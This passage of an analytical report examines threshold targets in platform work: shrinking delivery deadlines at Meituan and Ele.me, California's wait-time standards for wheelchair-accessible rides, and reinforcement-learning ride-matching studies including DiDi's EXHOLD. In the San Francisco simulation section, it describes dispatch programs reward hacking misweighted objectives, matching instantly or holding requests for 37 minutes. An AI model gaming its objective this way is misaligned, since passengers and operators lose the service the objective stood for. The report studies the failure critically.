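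- **Full-time riders** belonged to a local delivery station and had a base wage. One in Hunan lost 0.1 yuan (about 1.4 US cents) on each order if fewer than 98% of his deliveries were on time, and 0.2 yuan if fewer than 97% were.
- **Delivery stations** had to keep late orders to 3% or less. Otherwise the payment per order fell for the whole station, including its manager.

All of these are threshold targets, whose arithmetic the section on California covers.

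Meituan and Ele.me had a commercial reason to punish lateness. Peking University HSBC Business School's *Faster Deliveries and Smarter Order Assignments for an On-Demand Meal Delivery Platform* (2021) describes an analysis of two months of orders from a platform in Hangzhou, in which late deliveries reduced customers' future orders much more than early ones increased them. The companies could also have avoided lateness by promising slower delivery, but they were competing fiercely for customers, and restaurants wanted fast riders too.

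### How the loop works

Riders cannot make a kitchen or a lift go faster. One told *Renwu* that the only part of an order he controlled was the time on the road, so that is where riders make up for delays elsewhere. This can create a loop:

1. The platform sets a deadline based on past delivery times.
2. Riders speed or run red lights to meet it.
3. The platform records shorter delivery times.
4. The model trains on these records and predicts a shorter time for the next similar order, so the next deadline is shorter.

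Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, described this loop to Lai. Sun said that riders who hurry give the system more and more "short-duration data", and that when the data show everyone getting faster, the algorithm shortens the deadlines again.

In this invented example, an order involves a 5 km ride, which takes 20 minutes if the rider obeys the law. The kitchen, the lift and the handover take another 18 minutes, so a lawful delivery takes 38. The platform sets each deadline two minutes above the average recorded time, and the first is 40 minutes. Riders do not know how long the kitchen will take, so they aim to finish four minutes early.

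| | Deadline (minutes) | Recorded time (minutes) | Time on the road (minutes) | Average speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 36 | 18 | 17 |
| After update 1 | 38 | 34 | 16 | 19 |
| After update 2 | 36 | 32 | 14 | 21 |
| After update 3 | 34 | 30 | 12 | 25 |

A law-abiding rider is two minutes early at the start, just on time after the first update and four minutes late after the third. By then the other riders are averaging 25 km/h, which has been the legal top speed for electric bicycles in China since 2019, so any rider who stops at a red light has to break the speed limit elsewhere to maintain that average. The recorded time is no longer a measure of how long a safe delivery takes, as Goodhart's law would predict.

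The deadline falls by two minutes each time because the riders' safety margin of four minutes is larger than the platform's buffer of two. A buffer of four minutes would stop the fall, and so would a minimum that does not depend on riders' recorded times. If the platform always allowed 20 minutes for a 5 km ride, the deadline could not drop below 38 minutes.

The example assumes that every rider hurries, but careful riders would pull the average time back up unless the penalties drove them out of the job. Some recorded times are also false. Riders told *Renwu* that they sometimes marked an order as delivered while still waiting for an elevator, although a customer complaint could cost them 500 yuan. If the model trains on those records, deadlines can shorten even when nobody rides any faster.

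### What *Renwu* found

The investigation took nearly six months. *Renwu* spoke to about 30 riders, whose names it changed, as well as station managers, police officers and academics. Sun had been in contact with nearly 100 riders over almost four years. The companies' algorithm teams refused to discuss the system.

The clearest evidence of shrinking deadlines comes from Jin Zhuangzhuang, who managed a Meituan delivery station for three years. He remembered the longest time allowed for a 3 km delivery falling like this:

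| Year | Longest time allowed for 3 km |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 60 minutes |
| 2017 | 45 minutes |
| 2018 | 38 minutes |

An Ele.me rider in Beijing said the shortest time he was allowed for a 2 km delivery fell from 32 minutes to 30 in October 2019. A Meituan rider in Chongqing reported a drop from 50 minutes to 35 for orders of the same distance. These are recollections, not company records, but they fit an industry-wide figure Lai cites, that the average delivery took ten minutes less in 2019 than three years earlier.

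It is harder to show that the loop caused the fall. Jin said that Meituan had notified his station three times that it was speeding up deliveries, and a cut from 60 minutes to 45 looks more like a management decision than a model gradually learning from its data. Competition between the two companies gave managers a motive, and China Labour Bulletin's *Food delivery workers need a trade union to push for real change* (2020) dates their battle for market share from 2016. Better dispatching may also have saved time without any risk to riders. Meituan's engineers wrote in 2017 that four riders could deliver what had once taken five.

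Sun's account describes a plausible mechanism that nobody outside the companies has measured. Sun also talked to programmers and concluded that they were carrying out rules the platforms had set. If managers wanted the shorter delivery times, correcting the model would not help.

Some deadlines may have required illegal riding from the start. A video blogger who worked briefly for Meituan in Beijing found that its navigation gave her walking routes, which don't account for the direction of traffic. She also found that the delivery time was based on the shortest route. A rider in Guizhou had a screenshot of a route that sent him almost 2 km the wrong way along a road.

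### Crashes and their causes

*Renwu* supported its account with police figures. Sina Online and University of Hong Kong's *Food Delivery Platform* give two further counts for Shanghai.

| Place and period | Reported figures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, first half of 2017 | One food delivery rider killed or injured every 2.5 days | Lai |
| Shanghai, 2017 | 117 crashes involving food or parcel couriers; 9 people killed and 134 injured | Sina Online |
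| Chengdu, seven months of 2018 | Nearly 10,000 traffic violations by riders; 196 crashes; 155 people killed or injured | Lai |
| Shanghai, first half of 2019 | 325 crashes involving food delivery riders; 5 people killed | University of Hong Kong |

The numbers show that the work was dangerous, but not that it became more dangerous as deadlines shortened. They cover different groups and may be based on different definitions of a crash. Riders and orders were also increasing, so crashes could have risen even if the risk per delivery had stayed the same.

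Surveys of riders cannot easily settle the question either. Riders who feel more rushed may report more crashes, but they may also work longer hours or ride in heavier traffic, and a survey misses anyone who has died or left the job. Time pressure also comes from customers who call to complain and station managers with their own targets. To isolate the software's effect, researchers would need crash rates per kilometre for similar riders on similar routes with different deadlines.

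Riders' accounts are more direct evidence about their motives. One rider in Shanghai's suburbs said he rode against traffic on almost every order and saved about five minutes each time. Another Shanghai rider estimated that obeying the law would halve the orders he could deliver in a day. His estimate points to a reason to hurry besides the deadline, since a rider paid per order earns more by riding faster even when the deadline is generous.

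### The companies' response and the 2021 guidance

Both companies responded within a day or so of publication. Meituan apologised and promised riders an extra eight minutes, with lower penalties and longer times in dangerous weather, according to Caixin's *Driven by algorithms food giants delivery riders win small reprieve* (2020). Ele.me said it would let customers choose to wait five or ten minutes longer and would stop punishing riders with good records for individual late orders. Tang Jiansheng, a consumer protection official in Shanghai, objected that Ele.me was making customers bear the delay, according to Yicai Global's *Labor Conditions Expose Prompts Ele.me to Let Clients Forgive Late Food Deliveries*.

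On 26 July 2021, seven agencies led by the State Administration for Market Regulation told platforms in new guidance not to use the "strictest algorithm" as the standard for assessing riders. They also called for looser deadlines, pay above the minimum wage and social insurance. *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) traces the influence of the *Renwu* report on China's wider rules for algorithms. Companies have since adopted the government's wording. Hema, Alibaba's grocery chain, says in its description of its delivery algorithm that it is not guided by the shortest time or the strictest algorithm.

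In September 2021 Meituan published its method for setting delivery times. As Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021) explains, the company calculates four estimates and uses the longest:

- a machine-learning estimate based on the order and on local supply and demand
- a "city characteristic" time, which reflects the city's geography and traffic
- a "segment" time, which adds up how long each stage of a delivery typically takes
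- a "distance" time, based mainly on how far the rider has to go

Taking the longest estimate can stop the loop only if at least one of the four does not depend on how fast riders have been going. A distance time that assumes a fixed, lawful speed would stop it, as the 20-minute minimum does in the example. The segment time might not, because the "typical" ride takes less time when most riders speed. Meituan did not fully explain how much each estimate relied on past riding times.

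Meituan also said it was working on allowing extra time for holiday rushes, extreme weather and slow restaurants, and on showing customers a range of arrival times instead of an exact minute. In a written statement reported by Seow and Zhang (2021), the company said that it put rider safety first and that riders could contest unfair fines. Riders told the same reporters that they still took the blame for delays and that complaining was useless. Caixin pointed out that the changes might not fix the unsafe routes.

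### From fines to points

Fines for lateness lasted several more years. According to Zhao (2026), in *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商*, Meituan began replacing fines for full-time riders with service ratings in 2022, started a trial for crowdsourced riders in Quanzhou in December 2024, and introduced a points card modelled on China's driving licences in 2025. Riders lose points for late deliveries and earn them for punctual ones. Those whose scores fall too low have to take training or stop accepting orders for a time.

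By November 2026 the card covered the whole country, and Taobao Flash Sale, Alibaba's successor to Ele.me, had also ended its fines. Both commitments are part of agreements on work rules and algorithms that China's official trade union federation negotiated with 18 platforms. Together, these platforms cover more than 25 million workers in food delivery, ride-hailing, freight and parcels. The federation and its partners had published guidelines for these negotiations in March. The federation now plans further talks in individual cities and a system for checking that companies keep their promises.

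Lateness can still cost a rider money. A suspension means lost work, and Taobao Flash Sale pays a bonus to riders whose service scores are high enough, according to Yongpai's *算法治理落地！美团、淘宝闪购全面取消超时扣款* (2026). A rider who misses a 50-yuan bonus because of late orders loses as much as one who pays a 50-yuan fine. The points system is gentler mainly because a single late delivery matters less.

Meituan has also reduced the number of delays it blames on riders. Its system now adds time automatically in more than 30 situations, such as when a restaurant is slow or a customer does not answer the phone, as China Ningbo Net's *商家出餐晚了 配送超时由谁担责* (2026) reports.

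### Stopping the clock at red lights

Since 2022 Meituan has included an estimate of red-light waits in its delivery times. But the estimate is an average, so it doesn't fully cover a rider who waits longer than usual. Huxiu gives the example of a model that allows 40 seconds for a junction where a rider waits 100, which leaves the rider to make up 60 seconds elsewhere.

In late July 2026 Meituan began a trial in Suzhou that adds the actual waiting time at red lights to the deadline. The traffic authorities supply live data from the signals, and Meituan combines it with the rider's position, direction and route. Similar trials followed in other cities, including in parts of Beijing. Xinhua's *从“红灯停表”看算法向善* (2026) reports that between 13 August and 5 November Meituan extended the deadlines of 4.24 million orders in Beijing by an average of 45 seconds. Riders complained that the feature did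 not work at every junction and that it required them to use Meituan's navigation.

Stopping at a red light no longer uses up the time allowed for an order. But riders are paid per order, so a rider who runs the light can still earn more by finishing sooner and taking another job. Meituan tries to offset this incentive by rewarding riders who wait. In 2025 it gave nearly 1.28 million of these awards, totaling 70 million yuan, or about 55 yuan each (Yun Fei, 2026, *美团推进算法治理优化*).

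Customers may keep up some of the pressure too. A Meituan manager told Han (2026), in *骑手不需再为等灯延时买单*, that stopping the clock at red lights changes the time used to assess the rider, not the arrival time the customer sees. In 2020, *Renwu* found that a customer's app could show an arrival time ten minutes earlier than the rider's deadline, which led to arguments on the doorstep. Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026) reports that under the new rules, platforms will calculate customers' estimates using an average speed of no more than 15 km/h. This cap limits how far speeding can shorten the estimate, although waits at restaurants and lifts can still change it.

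Taobao Flash Sale wants a minimum delivery time for every order, so that platforms cannot compete by cutting delivery times. A manager there told Xinhua that some cities were already testing a 30-minute minimum, with good results. This would limit how far the deadline could fall, whatever the model learned, but 30 minutes may be generous for a short trip and too little for a long one.

### Working hours and measured effects

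A longer deadline does not help an exhausted rider. In a 2020 survey by a Beijing legal aid centre, cited by Caixin, more than 95% of food delivery workers said they worked over eight hours a day, and 28% said they worked 12 hours. Meituan now tells riders to rest after eight hours with active orders and logs them off after 12. Time between orders does not count, so a rider's whole day can be longer. Riders who need the money can also switch to another app.

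The results published so far are encouraging but limited. Yongpai reports that in some trial cities the rate of late orders rose by only about 0.8% after fines ended, while complaints fell by 12%. It does not give a source for these figures or specify whether the 0.8% is in percentage points. One rider said he no longer panicked at red lights. Another, who was usually punctual, said the change made little difference to him and that he would rather have five or ten more minutes per delivery.

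Meituan said that riders in Suzhou ran fewer red lights after the clock stop added an average of about two minutes to each order, but Huxiu's account gives no figure for the reduction. Most customers noticed no change, and some riders completed more orders. Huxiu warns that the extra orders could be a problem, because dispatch software might fill the added two minutes with more work and leave riders as rushed as before. Another Meituan trial addressed waits at restaurants, which riders would otherwise have to make up for on the road. Meituan gave restaurants free devices to manage when meals are ready and changed its dispatch rules, and riders' waits at those restaurants fell by 18% from a year earlier, according to Yun Fei.

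None of these figures covers injuries. Because Meituan ended fines in some cities before others, it could compare crash rates in the two groups of cities and publish the result. Liu Jing, a judge at China's Supreme People's Court, told Xinhua that regulators should use independent auditors to examine platforms' algorithms, main parameters and operating data. If regulators do this, an auditor with access to old versions of the model could check whether deadlines had shortened most on the routes where riders had been speeding.

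## California: wait-time standards for wheelchair-accessible rides

Delivery deadlines like Meituan's are threshold targets that put pressure on workers. A threshold can also lead a platform to favour some customers over others, because serving someone who has already waited past the limit no longer helps the platform meet its target.

Suppose ten passengers request a car, and the target is to reach 80% of them within 15 minutes. Under Plan A, the platform reaches eight passengers in 14 minutes and the other two in 90. Under Plan B, it reaches all ten in 16 minutes. Plan A meets the target, while Plan B scores zero. Other measures rank the plans the opposite way:

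| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share reached within 15 minutes | 80% | 0% | A |
| Mean wait | 29.2 minutes | 16 minutes | B |
| 90th percentile (the wait that nine of the ten do not exceed) | 90 minutes | 16 minutes | B |
| Longest wait, with a cap of 30 minutes | 90 minutes: fails | 16 minutes: passes | B |

A percentile helps only if it is high enough to include the passengers who wait longest. At the 80th percentile, Plan A would still look better, with a wait of 14 minutes compared with 16, because requiring an 80th percentile of at most 15 minutes is the same as requiring 80% of rides to arrive within 15 minutes.

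All these measures can fail if they count only completed rides. A Plan C that reached the same eight passengers in 14 minutes and turned the other two away would beat Plan B on every measure. A regulator can prevent this kind of reward hacking only by counting refusals too. In California, the parties argued for years over how to count refused requests for wheelchair-accessible rides.

### The fee and the offset

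California passed the TNC Access for All Act in 2018. TNC stands for transportation network company, the state's term for a ride-hailing company. The Act mainly concerns people who need a wheelchair-accessible vehicle, which has a ramp or lift and can carry a non-folding wheelchair. Since July 2019, companies have had to collect ten cents on every ride that starts in the state and pay the money to their regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC).

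A company can keep some of the money by improving its own accessible service. According to CPUC's *2024 Annual Benchmark Report* (2025), the company applies each quarter for an "offset" in each county. If it meets the standards in a county, it keeps the fees it collected there, up to the amount it spent on accessible service in that county; otherwise it keeps none of them. Unclaimed fees go into a fund that local transport agencies use to pay other providers.

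The Act requires companies to demonstrate "the presence and availability of drivers" with accessible vehicles. They must report how many of these vehicles operated in each hour, and how many requests ended in a ride, a cancellation or no driver. The rules set no minimum number of vehicles. Companies also report separately how long riders wait to be matched with a driver and how long they then wait to be picked up. They must account for their spending and show that they have publicised the service to disabled people.

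Uber and Lyft mostly pay outside firms to supply accessible vehicles and drivers, regardless of demand. These contracts account for about $68 million of the $73 million that companies had spent by June 2024. The companies therefore pay for the time these drivers spend waiting for rides, which they don't do for most ordinary drivers.

### What the standards count

Since April 2022, each county has had two time limits. In the first quarter for which a company claims an offset in a county, at least 50% of its completed accessible rides there must arrive within the shorter limit and 80% within the longer one. These shares rise to 75% and 90% by the eighth quarter. The company must also complete a minimum share of requests, starting at 50% in every county. It must provide more rides than in the previous quarter or the same quarter a year earlier.

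| Counties | Shorter limit | Longer limit | Minimum share of requests completed from the eighth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 75% |
| 18 others, including Los Angeles and San Diego | 25 minutes | 50 minutes | 70% |
| The remaining 39, including Riverside and Fresno | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 60% |

The response times cover only completed rides and leave out unfilled requests. The completion standard compares completed rides with all requests, so a request counts against the company if no driver accepts it or the passenger cancels it. If a driver cancels, the app offers the request to another driver.

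A company that only just met the standards in San Francisco would produce these results:

| Of every 1,000 requests | First quarter | Eighth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle arrives within 15 minutes | 250 | 563 |
| Vehicle arrives in 15 to 30 minutes | 150 | 112 |
| Vehicle takes longer than 30 minutes | 100 | 75 |
| No completed ride | 500 | 250 |

Earlier rules were looser. For the first few quarters, a company only had to shorten the median wait for completed rides, according to San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA. The time limits applied from April 2020, and a year later companies also had to increase either the number or the percentage of requests they completed. Streetsblog California's *California Seeks to Improve Wheelchair Service on Uber, Lyft* (2021) explains that a company could meet this last requirement by completing one extra ride, even if its percentage fell. For example,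 a company that went from completing 100 of 200 requests to 101 of 400 would have met it.

Requiring constant improvement could also be harsh. For the third quarter of 2021, Uber claimed $635,399 across seven counties. In three of them, including San Francisco, the share of rides that met the time limits had not improved since the previous quarter, so the commission approved only $62,569.

### The argument over unfilled requests

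CPUC's *Decision on Track 4 Issues* (2021) set the current standards, largely adopting a schedule that Uber had proposed. Disability groups wanted accessible service to become comparable with ordinary service, and asked for a minimum completion rate of 70% in the first year and 90% by the third. Uber called this unattainable. San Francisco wanted the same completion rates in every county, but Uber presented data showing that fewer ordinary rides are completed where population density is low. The commission accepted lower minimums for low-density counties.

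San Francisco also proposed adjusting the median wait to account for unfilled requests. The city would have divided the median by the share of requests completed, excluding those that passengers cancelled. A median of 12 minutes with 60% completed would count as 12 / 0.6 = 20 minutes, over the city's limit of 15. Uber and Lyft objected that this would penalise them twice, since the completion standard already covers unfilled requests.

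Lyft wanted the commission to count accepted requests instead of completed rides, because passengers can cancel for reasons outside a company's control. The city and the disability groups replied that passengers may cancel because the wait is too long. Lyft did support a minimum of 50%, because companies could otherwise deliberately refuse rides that would worsen their response times.

The parties also disagreed about a larger reward, called an exemption, which lets a company keep all its fees from a county for the next year. To earn one, a company must qualify for an offset four quarters in a row and, in each quarter, meet the shorter time limit on 80% of its rides. The Act refers to response times for "80 percent of WAV trips requested" (WAV means wheelchair-accessible vehicle). The commission applied the 80% to completed rides, reasoning that a response time ends when the vehicle arrives,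 so a request that no vehicle answers has no response time.

SFMTA called this a legal error because a company could earn an exemption in San Francisco while completing only 61% of requests, the fourth-quarter minimum. At that rate, the company would have to provide a ride within 15 minutes for only 49 of every 100 requests (80% of 61).

The commission could have counted an unfilled request as one that no vehicle answered within 15 minutes, even though, as it correctly said, such a request has no response time. A percentile depends only on the order of the waits, so unfilled requests can rank after the longest wait. The loophole has had little effect on exemptions so far, because no company had earned one under the new rules as of the commission's 2025 report.

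### What passengers received

Between July 2023 and June 2024, passengers made 152,159 requests for accessible rides, and companies completed 91,056 of them, or 60%. About 14% of the requests went unaccepted, and passengers cancelled about 25%. Companies completed 96% of requests for ordinary rides. If CPUC calculated both rates the same way, passengers cancelled no more than 4% of ordinary requests, so most people who cancelled an accessible ride had probably not just changed their minds.

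Service was better in the three counties where companies claimed offsets, but it varied among them:

| | San Francisco | San Mateo | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests completed, July 2023 to June 2024 | 83% | 75% | 66% |
| Uber's median wait, early to mid-2024 | 10 minutes | 16 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Lyft's median wait, April to June 2024 | 11 minutes | no figure | 19 minutes |
| Shorter time limit | 15 minutes | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |

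These medians are well within the limits, but wheelchair users still wait much longer than other passengers. In early 2022, Lyft's median wait in Los Angeles was 21 minutes for an accessible ride and 8 for an ordinary one. SFMTA's *2.3 Accessible Emerging Private Passenger Services* reports that Lyft drivers in San Francisco took an average of about 2 minutes to accept a request for an accessible ride and 17 to reach the passenger. The long drive suggests that too few accessible vehicles are nearby.

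Service has improved since the third quarter of 2019, when companies completed 19% of requests and found no driver for 63%. The size of the improvement is unclear because, until July 2023, companies had to report only on counties where they claimed an offset. Companies reported 2.4 times as many completed rides in the year to June 2024 as in the year before, but Uber had reported nothing for Los Angeles, its largest market in the state, for most of that earlier year. Seamless Bay Area's *California's Access for All program* finds that the scheme has made progress but struggles to provide reliable service.

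By June 2024 the commission had approved $43 million of the $48 million that companies had claimed. In the last year of that period, offsets averaged about $158 per completed ride, as much as the fees from nearly 1,600 ordinary rides. Counties with little ride-hailing therefore raise too little to pay for accessible service. In seven rural counties, about 20,000 people have difficulty walking, but the commission's table of unclaimed fees shows only about $700 for all seven, enough for four rides at the average cost. The commission has since hired a statewide administrator to expand service in counties without a local administrator.

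### Whether the standards distorted service

The rules would have allowed companies to refuse slow rides to protect their response times, especially before 2022, but the record does not show that they did. Such refusals could explain the many unfilled requests, but so could a shortage of vehicles. The local providers paid from the fund completed 62% of on-demand requests, about the same as Uber and Lyft, although these providers can receive money without meeting the standards that apply to the companies. The comparison is rough because the providers work in different places and their data have gaps.

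There is more evidence of an effect between counties. Uber claimed offsets for 13 counties in the first quarter of 2021 and a year later reported waits for eight. The standards became stricter in April 2022. In the year to June 2024, the two companies claimed offsets for only three counties, and the CPUC found no significant service anywhere else.

A company that expects to miss a county's standards has a financial reason not to offer accessible rides there, because it would get none of its spending back. The commission acknowledges that companies considered some counties but stayed out because they could not meet the response times. But the high cost per ride could have led Uber to withdraw even without stricter standards, and the timing alone is not enough to tell the two causes apart.

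The unclaimed fees show that results varied widely by area. In July 2026, CPUC's *Resolution TL-19157* (2026) distributed $1,373 for San Francisco, where companies had claimed back nearly all their fees, and $3.26 million for San Diego. It also distributed $4.99 million to five counties in the San Francisco Bay Area, including San Mateo and Santa Clara. Some of the amounts may cover different periods, but that could not explain such a large gap.

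The standards for on-demand rides have changed little since 2022. A 2023 decision set separate rules for rides booked in advance and required data from every county. In October 2025 the state extended the scheme to 2032, and in January 2026 CPUC's *Decision Closing Proceeding* (2026) ended the commission's rule-making. Uber's *Advice Letter No. 42A Supplement* (2026) still cites the 2021 decision in claiming an offset for the second quarter of 2026.

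The 2023 changes may make it possible to detect refusals of slow rides. Companies that claim offsets now report requests and completed rides for each census tract, an area of a few thousand people. If a company were refusing slow rides to protect its response times, it would complete fewer requests in tracts far from its vehicles, and the gap would widen in quarters when it was close to missing a time limit. A shortage of vehicles would also hurt distant tracts, but that effect would not depend on how close the company was to the limit. The same data could help show whether service differs by race or income, which the section on matching objectives covers for ordinary rides.

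## San Francisco data and DiDi: matching software that learns the wrong trade-off

Matching software can often shorten a passenger's wait to be matched with a driver by lengthening the wait for pickup, or the reverse. In simulations based on San Francisco trips, a poor choice of weights for the two waits left passengers waiting half an hour or more. DiDi has tried to learn the right balance from the behaviour of passengers and drivers, and has tested the result in Brazil.

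### When it pays to wait

Suppose the nearest free driver is nine minutes away. The platform can match the passenger with that driver now, or hold the match for two minutes in case another driver finishes a trip three minutes away. If that happens, the passenger waits 2 + 3 = 5 minutes. If not, the wait is 2 + 9 = 11 minutes. When the chance of a closer driver is *p*, the average wait with holding is 11 − 6*p* minutes, which is less than nine minutes only if *p* is more than one third.

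Delaying a match in this way is called hold control. Ordinary batching makes every request wait a few seconds, whereas hold control makes a request wait longer when the delay is expected to be worthwhile. Holding also keeps the distant driver free for a closer passenger, but the passenger who is waiting may give up.

For several years, researchers have trained software to make this decision. *Optimizing Online Matching for Ride-Sourcing Services with Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes software that tries to shorten pickups by deciding separately for each request whether to delay it. In *Timing the Match* (2025), Bao, Gao and colleagues trained a single program to minimise total waiting time by deciding when to match everyone who was waiting.

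A designer who counts both waits has to decide how much weight to give each. Unequal weights can also be sensible, since passengers may mind waiting less once they can see their car on the map.

### Training on San Francisco trips

In *RAST-MoE-RL*, Tang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested how much the weights matter. They built a simulator from the trip records that Uber and Lyft filed with California's regulator for 2019, when San Francisco had about 170,000 completed ride-hailing trips a day. The simulator divides the city into zones, and traffic speeds vary by zone and hour. At each step, a program decides for each zone whether to match waiting passengers now or hold them.

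Tang and colleagues trained the program mainly with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the program's behaviour. Their best network contained 16 smaller networks, called experts, and used four of them for each decision. Some experts were active mostly in rush hours and others in quiet periods.

In slightly simplified notation, the reward at each step is:

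reward = −(*a* × *M* + *b* × *P*) − λ × (*g* − 0.05)

*M* and *P* are the hours of matching wait and pickup wait that the step adds, and *a* and *b* are their weights. The last part is a penalty for poor service, where *g* is the share of requests with a late match or pickup and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Tang and colleagues compared this adaptive reward with versions with fixed weights. They tested every program on periods that were not used in training. The table shows average waits for PPO with 16 experts.

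| Weights (matching : pickup) | Matching wait (seconds) | Pickup wait (seconds) | Total (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:1 | 0 | 1,746 | 1,746 |
| 4:1 | 257 | 536 | 793 |
| 1:1 | 283 | 508 | 791 |
| 1:4 | 1,387 | 501 | 1,888 |
| 1:8 | 2,236 | 456 | 2,692 |
| Adaptive | 181 | 524 | 705 |

Weights between 1:1 and 4:1 give about the same total wait, but going from 4:1 to 8:1 more than triples the pickup wait.

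### Matching too soon and holding too long

With weights of 8:1, the program matched everyone immediately, and the average pickup took 29 minutes. Immediate matching used up the nearby drivers and caused the kind of wild goose chase that Castillo and colleagues describe. When a simple rule in the same simulator sent the nearest available driver at once, passengers waited 212 seconds for a match and 825 seconds for pickup. They had to wait for a match once the nearby drivers had run out. The trained program probably avoided this wait by sending drivers from much farther away.

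The program did well on its own objective, but the objective's weights were wrong. With a weight of 8 on matching and 1 on pickup, its average waits give a penalty of 8 × 0 + 1,746 = 1,746 points, compared with 8 × 181 + 524 = 1,972 for the adaptive program.

With weights of 1:8, the program held requests for an average of 37 minutes, which shortened the pickup by only 52 seconds compared with equal weights. Tang and colleagues describe both extremes as reward hacking, but the weights alone do not explain this one, because the adaptive program would have done better under the same weights. Its waits would give a penalty of 181 + 8 × 524 = 4,373 points, compared with 2,236 + 8 × 456 = 5,884 for the program that held requests for 37 minutes.

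One possible explanation is that training counts each step's penalties 1% less than those of the step before. With weights of 1:8, delaying a 500-second pickup by one step reduces the penalty by 1% of 8 × 500, or 40 points, while each extra second of matching wait adds one point. If the steps are shorter than 40 seconds, the program can improve its score by repeatedly holding the same request. With equal weights, the reduction is only 5 points, so there is much less reason to hold. The program may also have learned a strategy that worked in the training periods but not in the test periods.

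The same failures appeared in all four versions that Tang and colleagues compared, which had 8 to 32 experts and used two training methods. Improving the network helped much less than improving the weights. With the adaptive reward, a plain network had a total wait of 785 seconds, only 11% longer than the best network's.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

The adaptive reward tolerates late service for up to 5% of requests. When more than 5% are late, λ rises, so each further late request costs more. When fewer are late, λ falls, though never below zero:

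new λ = max(0, λ + ξ × (*g* − 0.05))

The constant ξ controls how quickly λ changes. If ξ is 2 and 9% of requests are late, λ rises by 2 × (0.09 − 0.05) = 0.08. If only 3% are late, it falls by 0.04. Matching everyone immediately causes late pickups, and holding them too long causes late matches, so either mistake raises λ. In the training run that Tang and colleagues plot, λ climbed from near zero while service was poor and then settled.

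Compared with equal weights, the adaptive reward cut the matching wait by 36% but lengthened the pickup wait by 3%. Total waiting time fell by 11%, a worthwhile gain. Tang and colleagues report that the adaptive reward shortened both waits relative to all the fixed weights, but their figures show this only for some, such as 4:1.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from the penalty, because the adaptive version also adjusts the weight on pickups according to traffic. This encourages holding when roads are clear and discourages it when they are busy. Changing the tolerance from 5% to 2.5% or 7.5% made little difference, with matching waits of 181 to 193 seconds and pickup waits of 524 to 538 seconds.

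The penalty is a threshold target, like California's time limits, though Tang and colleagues do not say how many minutes make a request late. Because the reward also counts every extra minute of waiting, serving late passengers sooner still raises it. But if there were too few drivers to keep lateness under 5%, λ, the penalty's weight, would keep rising until the penalty outweighed everything else. The program could then score best by no longer serving passengers who had already waited past the limit.

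The reward also leaves out drivers' earnings. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that platforms must balance efficiency against drivers' interests, but they report only passengers' waiting times from their simulations.

### DiDi's hand-written reward

On a real platform, most passengers would cancel rather than wait 37 minutes for a match, and a company can use those cancellations to train its software. *EXHOLD* (Liu, Wan and Lu, 2026) describes how DiDi did this in Brazil.

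EXHOLD delays individual pairings of a driver with a request. It rates each pairing on a four-level scale and shows the request immediately to drivers at the best level. Drivers at the other levels may have to wait up to 30 seconds to see it, with longer waits for worse ratings. While a driver waits, the passenger can still get a different one.

DiDi's staff wrote the reward by hand. The table shows the example values that Liu and colleagues publish, but omits a small adjustment for waiting times.

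| Outcome | Reward with no hold | Reward at the longest hold level |
|---|---|---|
| Completed trip | +1.00 | +0.55 |
| Passenger cancels before a driver accepts | −0.60 | −0.78 |
| Passenger cancels after a driver accepts | −1.20 | −1.92 |
| Driver cancels after accepting | −0.80 | −1.09 |
| No response, or another outcome | −0.20 | −0.20 |

Holding never raises the reward for a given outcome, so it increases the expected reward only if it makes a better outcome more likely. Suppose a pairing has a 50% chance of ending in a completed trip and a 50% chance of ending with the passenger cancelling after the driver accepts. Without a hold, the expected reward is 0.5 × 1.00 − 0.5 × 1.20 = −0.10. The longest hold improves on that only if it raises the chance of completion to about 74%.

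A separate calculation uses the past week's data to turn the four levels into hold times. It limits unnecessary holds to 1% of the pairings that would have led to a completed trip anyway.

The values in the table depend on who cancels, but the platform's record of this can be misleading. *Dynamic Adjustment of Matching Radii under the Broadcasting Mode* (2023) describes drivers who take detours on the way to an unwanted pickup until the passenger cancels, which spares the driver a penalty. The platform then records a cancellation by the passenger, although it was the driver who didn't want the trip.

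DiDi tested EXHOLD for 21 days in five Brazilian cities, from 21 December 2025. Compared with the company's earlier rules, it raised the completion rate by 0.49% and driver income by 0.50%. DiDi also tried variants of the system in live service:

| Variant | Completion rate | Driver income |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | +0.49% | +0.50% |
| Same reward at every hold level | −0.47% | +0.03% |
| No adjustment for waiting times | +0.07% | −0.29% |
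| Fixed 30-second hold for the worst level only | −2.74% | −3.30% |

The results depend heavily on details of the reward and the hold times. DiDi's choice of weights also affected whose cancellations were prevented. In another variant, which penalised drivers' cancellations more heavily, these fell by 1.06% instead of 0.92%, but passengers' cancellations after acceptance fell by only 1.20% instead of 1.99%.

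### A reward model trained on completed trips

The right weights may differ between cities and times of day, and retuning them by hand is laborious. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN-HOLD*, replaced the hand-written reward with a reward model. Nobody asked passengers or drivers which outcomes they preferred. The researchers inferred preferences from DiDi's records by pairing a decision that led to a completed trip with a related one that did not:

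- **Same request:** one driver does not take the trip, and another completes it after an offer made within the next ten minutes.
- **Same driver:** within an hour, a driver completes one trip but not another.
- **Same local market:** at almost the same moment, one pairing in an area leads to a completed trip and another does not.

In every pair, the completed trip counts as the better outcome. The comparisons hold some circumstances constant. For example, if a passenger's request fails with one driver and succeeds with another, the destination cannot explain the difference.

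The reward model gives each decision a score, *r*. Training uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one option beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

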